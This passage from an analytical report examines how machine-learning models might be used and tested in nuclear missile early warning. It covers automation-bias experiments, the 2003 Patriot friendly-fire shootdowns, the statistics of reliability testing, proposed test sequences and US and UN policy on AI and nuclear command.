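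After most answers, the participant received advice and could change the answer. The advice came from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, which the experimenters described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Combining these three factors gave eight conditions, and in a ninth there was no advice.

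People changed their answers after 23 per cent of the advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points. People's background in AI made a larger difference. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answers after 18 per cent of AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

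Horowitz and Kahn interpret the rise and fall as distrust among novices, excessive trust among people who know a little about AI, and better judgement among those who know more. The rates at which people changed their answers cannot establish this alone, because people who change a wrong answer after correct advice are using the aid well. Another result supports the claim that judgement improves with knowledge. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

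These participants were very different from warning crews. They had a few minutes' practice and faced no consequences for mistakes. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system is right in almost every quiet period. An experiment with ten pictures cannot reproduce the effect of years without incident.

### Cadets, soldiers and officers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. (The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they are shares of all the easier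 trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.)

The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of those trials, and concludes that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. That conclusion is doubtful because only about half of the advice was correct, so the figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. According to the paper, the analysis was restricted to trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its 1,592 civilian trials are close to the 1,580 or so expected without that restriction (702 people, five easier pictures each, and AI advice on 45 per cent of them).

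The lower rate of following wrong advice is more credible, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but the cadets were also volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. As future officers, the cadets are closer to warning crews than the general public is, but they had no training in missile warning.

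A larger study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found distrust of AI advice, according to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In two experiments, participants used a realistic replica of an AI system for choosing targets and tended to reject its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The participants and equipment were closer to military practice than those in the study using aircraft pictures. But rejecting a targeting recommendation is usually the cautious option, because it means not striking, whereas rejecting an alarm could mean missing an attack. The same person might therefore behave differently as a warning operator.

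Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. This group is closer to the people who advise leaders. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find which ones affect opinion. It measured how much the officers trusted AI for strategic decisions, but not whether they would act on a particular warning.

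### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a battery also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

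The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot intercepted all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18 per cent, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements. The system's success against missiles did not show how it would treat friendly aircraft.

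People had the final say over firing in both shootdowns. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot's computers classified each object and displayed the result as an icon on a screen. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, with a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot crews now train on similar situations to counter this bias.

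Crews' trust in Patriot was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. SpaceNews reports that the panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying the identification fault was "not exactly a surprise".

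A sceptical Patriot operator would have had little independent evidence to check the icon against, and holding fire meant risking death if the icon was right. Missile-warning crews have more time and do not fire weapons themselves, but they too would have little to check a warning against if a fusion model's label replaced the separate infrared and radar data. Giving a person the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person can see only the machine's conclusion.

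### Showing uncertainty to the people who decide

Words such as "likely" are quick to read, but people take them to mean different probabilities. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped to write it, meant about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Using a number would have exposed the disagreement, although it would not have shown who was right.

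No public experiment appears to have compared how missile-warning crews respond to probabilities given as numbers or words, or as single figures or ranges. A range such as "between 5 and 60 per cent" shows a leader that the analysts know little, which "30 per cent" does not. But a leader in a hurry might remember only the 60, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

The aircraft experiments show that the way an adviser is described can change decisions. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when testing was said to be still under way. Comparable civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It probably would be in real life, but in the experiment the description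 made cadets more willing to follow advice that was right equally often in both cases.

Explanations also seem to affect behaviour. In the Israeli study, adding them made personnel less averse to the system's recommendations and led them to evaluate these more thoughtfully. Less aversion helps if the recommendations are good but is harmful if they are wrong. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that research made users check the output independently.

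Access to raw data has the best historical support. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected false attack displays because they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. These were real decisions by trained warning staff, but two cases without a comparison group cannot show how often such access helps. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output, until a machine-learning upgrade removed his access. He has less than two minutes to report. An operator with so little time could not study every image, so the display would have to make a few decisive measurements easy to find, and crews would need to practice reading them.

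### Decide under attack

A better display cannot give a president much more time. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed changing the decision instead. He saw two unacceptable risks in launch under attack: the president might fail to respond to a real attack, or order a nuclear response to a false warning.

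Under his "decide under attack" proposal, the president could order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proved false. In the version Falcone and colleagues describe, the president could prepare the submarines and land-based missiles for a delayed strike but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid escalation if the warning was wrong. Further sensor data, or the impact of the warheads, would then show whether the attack was real. If the president died or lost contact in the meantime, the forces would still carry out the order.

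In the earlier example of a 25-minute flight, the president has to send an order to launch before impact by minute 21. If the president instead uses minute 21 to order a strike for minute 45, the warheads will either have landed or not by minute 25. If a cancellation takes 4 minutes to reach the crews, the president can send it as late as minute 41. Operators could also report a warning quickly and keep checking it without fearing that a correction would come too late.

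One objection is that the attack might destroy the land-based missiles before the delayed strike. Falcone and colleagues reply that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in simulations that hundreds of these missiles would probably survive. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty and not worth hitting. No such attack has ever happened, so both results depend on assumptions about the accuracy and number of Russian weapons. Submarines at sea strengthen the reply because they do not have to fire early to survive.

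Communications are a harder problem. If the delayed strike needed a second order, an attack that cut off the president could prevent retaliation. The proposal therefore lets the strike proceed unless the president cancels it, but then a communications failure during a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then block the cancellation. They answer that the delay would leave time to use other channels, which would still work because no warheads had landed. That is plausible for an ordinary false alarm, but less reassuring against an adversary who had prepared to attack those channels too.

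The option to cancel might also make presidents more willing to order a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a president would order an immediate launch in 1 per cent of false alarms that reached that stage, but a delayed launch in 20 per cent. The delayed option would cause fewer mistaken launches only if cancellation failed less than once in 20 attempts. Nobody knows the real figures, but making cancellation reliable would need as much attention as making launch reliable.

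The remaining objection to delaying a launch is that it could weaken deterrence. Official American guidance, quoted in War on the Rocks, keeps prompt launch available to maximise decision time, preserve options and discourage a surprise first strike. Critics of delay can add that an adversary might be more tempted to attack if it expected to destroy American missiles in their silos.

Falcone and colleagues answer that delay could strengthen deterrence against an enemy who combined a real attack with cyberattacks on the warning system. Such an enemy might hope that confusion would stop the president from responding at all, and a delayed order would make that less likely. This argument is convincing only if enough weapons survive, so it depends partly on the disputed calculations about survival. A president who was confident of those calculations could wait for proof without a new policy. The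 proposal adds a way to order retaliation before contact is lost, and its safety depends on being able to stop that retaliation after a false alarm.

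## Testing a warning system for an attack that has never happened

No government can stage a nuclear attack to test its warning system. Validation means gathering evidence that a system is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. In early warning, that evidence has to come from quiet periods, ordinary launches, simulations and exercises, and basic statistics limits how much anyone can conclude from it.

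### What a record without errors proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time is roughly 3/n:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. The true rate could be higher, but then the testers were lucky.

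The assumed false-alarm rate in the earlier examples was 10⁻⁵ per ten-minute window, or about one false alarm every two years. To show that a system's rate is no higher than this, testers have to run it for 300,000 windows, about 5.7 years, without a false alarm. If it gives one false alarm during the test, they need about 474,000 windows, or nine years.

If a system detects 59 test launches without a miss, that shows its miss rate is below about 5 per cent for similar launches. If it misses one, the test needs 93 launches to show the same thing. Northrop Grumman's false-track software discarded no real event in its proof-of-concept study. But if the sample contained 85 missiles, the software could still discard up to about 3.5 per cent of real missiles, or seven in an attack by 200 missiles of the same kinds.

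Recordings can shorten the wait, because a computer may be able to replay ten years of archived data, or about 526,000 windows, in days. But the archive is a fair test only if the model was not trained on it, and it doesn't show how the model will handle data from the satellites that replace past sensors.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but successive ten-minute windows are not. Suppose a model gives false alarms only when the sun is at a certain angle, which happens for a few days each year. A test lasting 5.7 years then contains about six independent trials rather than 300,000. Six seasons without a false alarm show only that the chance of one in a given season is below about 39 per cent.

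### Why tests cannot establish very high reliability

Some civil aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that testing falls several orders of magnitude short of confirming such a figure for complex software.

They used Bayes' theorem. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability R that it will run for a further time t is:

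$$R = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After any failure-free run, a system has a 50 per cent chance of another of the same length. An assessor would therefore have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. If a warning system has gone 5.7 years without a false alarm, the chance that it will go another 30 years without one is about 16 per cent.

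An assessor may have good reasons to start with more confidence, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

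A development method's past success is also weak evidence that its next system will be reliable. If a method has produced a reliable enough system all eight times it has been used, an assessor with no prior opinion should put the chance of a ninth success at only 90 per cent. There is no public record of even one learned model that has proved reliable in nuclear warning.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument and still thought it valid. They explained that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it, correcting readers who believed they had set a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt had then shifted from the number of tests to the test equipment and the software that checks the answers. For missile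 warning, even a million simulated attacks would leave doubts about the missile simulator.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe two opposing views. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults because nobody can measure them and people can easily deceive themselves with the numbers. Others use the 1993 argument to defend certifying software on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists even if nobody expresses it as a probability. This seems right for early warning, where leaders have to decide how far to trust an alarm, but a probability helps them only if they also know how little testing supports it.

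Later researchers have tried to avoid overstating reliability when an assessor's assumptions are doubtful. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then derives the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs and the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this approach to the probability that software will keep running without failure.

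Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may depend on one another, a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible explanation is that a perfect record may mean the tests keep repeating the same easy case. This could be true of a warning system tested on ten years of quiet windows.

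Two different systems can support a stronger claim than either could alone. Littlewood and John Rushby proposed pairing a complex system, A, with one so simple that it may contain no faults at all, B. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the resulting calculation is simple arithmetic:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ has a fault})$$

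If a learned detector misses 1 launch in 100 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a simple rule-based detector has any fault, the chance that both miss a given launch is at most 1 in 10,000. This limit applies to the whole system only if either detector can raise an alarm on its own, which increases the number of false alarms. The rule-based detector also needs good data, because even faultless software will miss a launch that does not appear in its satellite data.

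### A sequence of tests

No public official text appears to set out a full test sequence for a machine-learning model for missile warning. The sequence below is based on Pentagon requirements for military AI and on the ways such a model is likely to fail.

| Step | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the permitted use | Staff use a launch detector to judge intent |
| 2. Record where the data came from | Old labels, guesses treated as measurements, one source counted several times |
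| 3. Hold out whole missile types and sensors | Shortcuts that also work on a random test sample |
| 4. Check the simulator against real launches | A wrong estimate of thrust or burn time |
| 5. Replay past false alarms | A mistake that an earlier system already made |
| 6. Test degraded and deceptive inputs | High confidence when a sensor is faulty or an enemy is spoofing it |
| 7. Run in shadow operation | Delays, overloads and odd inputs missing from the archive |
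| 8. Test crews with the model | Misread scores and unquestioned labels |
| 9. Set limits for withdrawal | A gradual decline that nobody acts on |
| 10. Retest after each update | New errors that retraining introduces |

The model's permitted use has to be defined narrowly enough to test. A better definition than the vague "supports missile warning" would be "ranks infrared tracks from these satellites, for up to 20 simultaneous launches of the listed missile types, for analysts who can also see the images". Testers can check each part of that definition, and a commander who faces 200 launches knows that the attack is outside the model's permitted use.

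Random test samples are too easy for the third step because they contain the same types of missile and sensor as the training data. Suppose an archive covers 12 types of missile. Engineers can train the model on 11, test whether it recognises the twelfth as a missile, and repeat this for each type. Even if it succeeds all 12 times, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for new types is about 22 per cent. Adding more flights of the same 12 types would not lower that limit.

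Engineers can hold out sensors in the same way. They should also change conditions both one at a time and several together. In the Air Force's target-recognition experiment, the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles could each be old or new, and testing all eight combinations would have shown which change made performance worse.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires testers to have an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. But the manual does not require testers to hold out whole missile types, and it allows synthetic data in the independent set. If the testers and developers simulated flights using the same mistaken thrust estimate, both sets would contain the error even though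 they shared no examples.

For the fourth step, engineers should record the simulator's predictions for the next real launch before it happens, so that the flight is an independent test. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), the US Department of Defense's manual on simulations used as test evidence, bars testers from validating a simulation with the data used to build it. It also requires them to approve each simulation for a particular use, so approval for single launches would not extend to a salvo.

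Where no real data exist, the manual allows testers to validate parts of a simulation separately, or to use physical laws to extend results beyond the tested range, as long as they state how uncertain the results are. For a salvo, they could check the simulated plumes against single launches and the simulated sensor against several bright sources at once. The manual also says that the lack of real data may prevent approval in some cases. An attack by hundreds of missiles seems close to such a case, although familiar physics could support part of the simulation.

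A useful replay of a past false alarm must include the sensor data as well as the false message. In 1979, for example, the display showed an attack while the sensors detected nothing. Testers could also use the 147 detections that American officers discussed in special conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, if the recordings survive. If the model judged all of them correctly, testers could estimate that its error rate on similar cases was below about 2 per cent. The three famous alarms are too few to support such an estimate, but a model that failed on one of them would not be ready.

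In the sixth step, testers switch off sensors, delay messages, add cloud and noise, and try to deceive the model. The 3/n rule does not apply to deception, because an adversary does not choose inputs at random. Suppose the model fails on one input in a million. A random test of 300,000 inputs has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the weakness, but an adversary who finds it can exploit it every time. The AI manual therefore requires tests against data poisoning and attempts to evade the model. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but the model may still have some that the testing team did not find.

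### Shadow operation and tests with crews

In shadow operation, the model runs on live data, but its output does not affect decisions. Engineers can compare the output with the crews' judgements and with what later turned out to be true. Crews should not see the output during this period, because it might influence their judgements, and the comparison would then overstate how well the model performed.

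Six months of shadow operation at 6,500 events a month would provide 39,000 tracks, nearly all false. If the tracks are independent, that is enough to measure the share of false tracks the model removes to within about half a percentage point. But at the ratio Sodders reported, only about 30 of the tracks would be real missiles. Even if the model dismissed none of them, the true rate of wrong dismissals could still be almost 10 per cent. Shadow operation is therefore much better for measuring how much work a model saves than how often it misses real missiles.

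It also cannot show how people will behave once they rely on the model. Writing about military AI in general, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operation. The Pentagon's AI manual requires testers to examine whether users can interpret the system's decisions and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly.

Testing a warning crew means running exercises in which the model is sometimes wrong. In some, it should classify a real missile as a false alarm, and in others it should report with high confidence that sunlight on a cloud is a missile. If 20 crews each face one wrong output and all of them catch it, the share of similar crews that would miss it could still be as high as 14 per cent. Crews would also probably be more alert than on an ordinary night because they would know they were in an exercise.

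Exercises can cause false alarms, as in 1979, when a test scenario reached the live display. Simulated attacks therefore need to run on equipment that cannot send messages to the operational system. Labeling each message "exercise" is weaker protection, because software can drop the label.

Before a model goes into use, commanders should decide which errors would make them withdraw it. For example, if they allow an average of one false alarm every two years, they could withdraw the model after two in the same month. A model that met the standard would produce two in a month by chance only about once a century. Wrongly dismissing even one real missile might be enough to suspend the model while engineers investigate. Setting these limits early avoids an argument during a crisis over whether the latest error was bad luck.

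Withdrawing the model also requires a fallback. Crews who have worked with it for years may no longer be able to sort tracks without it, so they need regular practice with the older tools.

### Retesting a model that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version tested, so frequent updates conflict with long tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that engineers would need another long run without failure to be confident that it had not. Retraining a neural network can be a much larger change than a repair, because it may alter every parameter.

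At about five real missile launches a month, collecting 59 fresh launches takes a year. If the warning unit now tracks thousands of launches in two years, as Grim reported, collecting 59 might take only a few weeks. Even then, fresh launches could not validate a model that changed every day.

DIU's request for threat-analysis software illustrates the conflict. The software is supposed to update its models of weapons' performance in real time, and DIU lists automated retraining and deployment among the features that would distinguish a bid. Vendors must document their models, but they don't have to show that they can validate performance against representative operational cases, an ability DIU lists only as another distinguishing feature.

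Updating a missile's estimated burn time can change which tracks raise an alarm, and so can retraining a classifier. Both kinds of update therefore need version numbers and tests.

A practical compromise is to freeze the version in use and release updates on a schedule. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every disagreement. A year's archive contains about 78,000 events. If the two versions disagree on 0.2 per cent of them, analysts have 156 to review, which they could do in days. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites methods for using evidence that a new system improves on its predecessor. These methods could reduce the testing needed for a small update, but comparing the two versions cannot reveal errors that both make.

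Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose developers submit 20 versions that each miss 5 per cent of launches, and testers try each version on a separate set of 59 launches. The chance that at least one version passes without a miss is about 63 per cent. Testers can limit the number of attempts or require a larger test for each new one.

An adversary may introduce a missile that a frozen model cannot recognise. Until a retrained version has passed its tests, operators could use a temporary written rule, such as referring every launch from a certain region to a specialist. Such a rule is crude, but an engineer can read it and remove it. The AI manual also requires support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a fielded system performs badly.

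### Giving the model a smaller job

If tests cannot show that a model is reliable enough for a critical job, designers can give it a less critical one. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the whole system so that no complex program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Designers of early warning systems could take the same approach and give machine learning one of several limited roles.

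A model that flags faulty sensors is the easiest of these to test. Sensors break down fairly often, and engineers can usually find out why, so the archive should contain confirmed faults to check the model's flags against. The model should prompt a check but leave the sensor on, because a real attack might be causing the unusual readings.

Ranking tracks is also relatively safe, as long as every track stays on the screen. At 6,500 tracks a month, crews receive about nine an hour and could look at all of them. During a large attack, though, a low rank could have the same effect as discarding the track. If analysts had time for only 25 of 200 tracks, as in the earlier example, they would not examine the other 175. Testers therefore need to measure how many real missiles appear near the top of the list during a salvo, as well as whether the software keeps the lower-ranked tracks on the screen.

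In the third role, a rule-based system still detects possible attacks, and the model can only mark an alarm as doubtful. Because the model cannot raise alarms, it cannot add false ones. This is attractive if a mistaken launch is the main fear, and it resembles what Petrov did in 1983.

But the model can cause a miss by dismissing a real attack. Suppose it marks 80 per cent of false alarms and 2 per cent of real ones as doubtful. If operators discarded every doubtful alarm, false alarms would fall from one every two years to one every ten. The share of attacks detected would fall from 99 to about 97 per cent.

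Whether it is reasonable to discard an alarm marked doubtful depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, an alarm on a quiet day had a 0.2 per cent chance of being real, and a doubtful mark reduces that to about 1 in 21,000. In the severe crisis, when leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 per cent, the alarm had an 87 per cent chance of being real. The same mark reduces that to about 15 per cent, which is too high to discard the alarm.

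The mark should therefore lower confidence in the alarm without removing it, and a second sensor that detects the attack should override the mark. As with an abstention, operators also need a reason they can check, such as "resembles sunlight on cloud".

Showing that the model wrongly dismisses no more than 2 per cent of real launches would require it to accept 149 real launches without an error. Even that result would be little evidence of how it would handle a new missile, or an adversary who had learned how to make a launch look doubtful.

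States will also judge the trade-off differently. The United States could still retaliate from submarines after a missed warning, but a state that fears losing most of its weapons in a first strike has more reason to reject any tool that might cause it to miss one. A doubt-only model therefore suits a government willing to wait for proof and fits well with a policy such as Winnefeld's "decide under attack".

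### What the rules require

American test policy requires evidence of how well a military AI system performs, but the laws and resolutions specifically about AI and nuclear weapons deal with human control instead.

The two Pentagon manuals, both dated 9 December 2024, are the most detailed official texts. The AI manual covers systems bought through the normal acquisition process and some others, including missile defence and secret programmes. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of real cases that a model finds), as well as plans for monitoring the model in use. The manual sets no minimum score, so each programme has to justify its own. This is sensible because the manual covers everything from maintenance software to weapons.

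The procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and exclude generative AI until test methods mature. They would cover a track classifier but not a language model that summarised intelligence for strategic warning, which is an important gap.

The simulation manual falls under a broader instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), which also covers the data that go with simulations. Newer guidebooks add practical advice, including the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September (Department of Defense, 2025). Instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks describe how to do it, according to official slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Pentagon's developmental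 test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult and that the methods are still emerging.

The manuals' effect also depends on who enforces them. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued them, reviews major programmes' test plans and approves exceptions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. A smaller office could still review a few nuclear programmes closely, but it would have less capacity to examine training data and simulators in detail.

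Civil aviation is a useful comparison because it has long had numerical safety targets. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised its software guidance for accepting good practice in place of proof that programs met those targets. Operating experience cannot fully provide that proof either. To confirm a failure rate below one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have to operate for about 820 years without a failure. But those aircraft do their real job every day, so common faults appear. A warning system's daily operation tests whether it avoids false alarms, but not whether it would report a nuclear attack.

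In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. The paper covers models that assist people or work with them, provided the models stop learning before approval, so it would not cover a warning model that retrained itself in service.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 states US policy on AI and nuclear weapons. In the passage Hays quotes, the policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use the weapons. The passage also mentions checking that orders come from the proper authority, but it sets no standard for the accuracy of the warning on which the president acts.

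The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 80/23* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar these systems from starting decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions malfunction, hallucinations and misleading outputs, but the resolution does not require states to test for them or report error rates.

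The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China, which is not listed as an opponent, must have abstained. These votes do not show that all nuclear-weapon states reject human control, since the resolution itself cites a British and French commitment to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

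General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so even a testing requirement would have depended on states' cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants in UN talks in Geneva on military AI again stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. Under that principle, a model with an unknown error rate could supply the warning as long as a person made the decision.

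The 2025 resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. The committee voted on that resolution on 6 November last year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, so a successor resolution might come to a vote at about the same time this year. The Assembly could use it to ask states to describe how they test warning models, without asking them to reveal the results. States might still refuse, because even a list of test conditions could show an adversary which conditions they had not tested.
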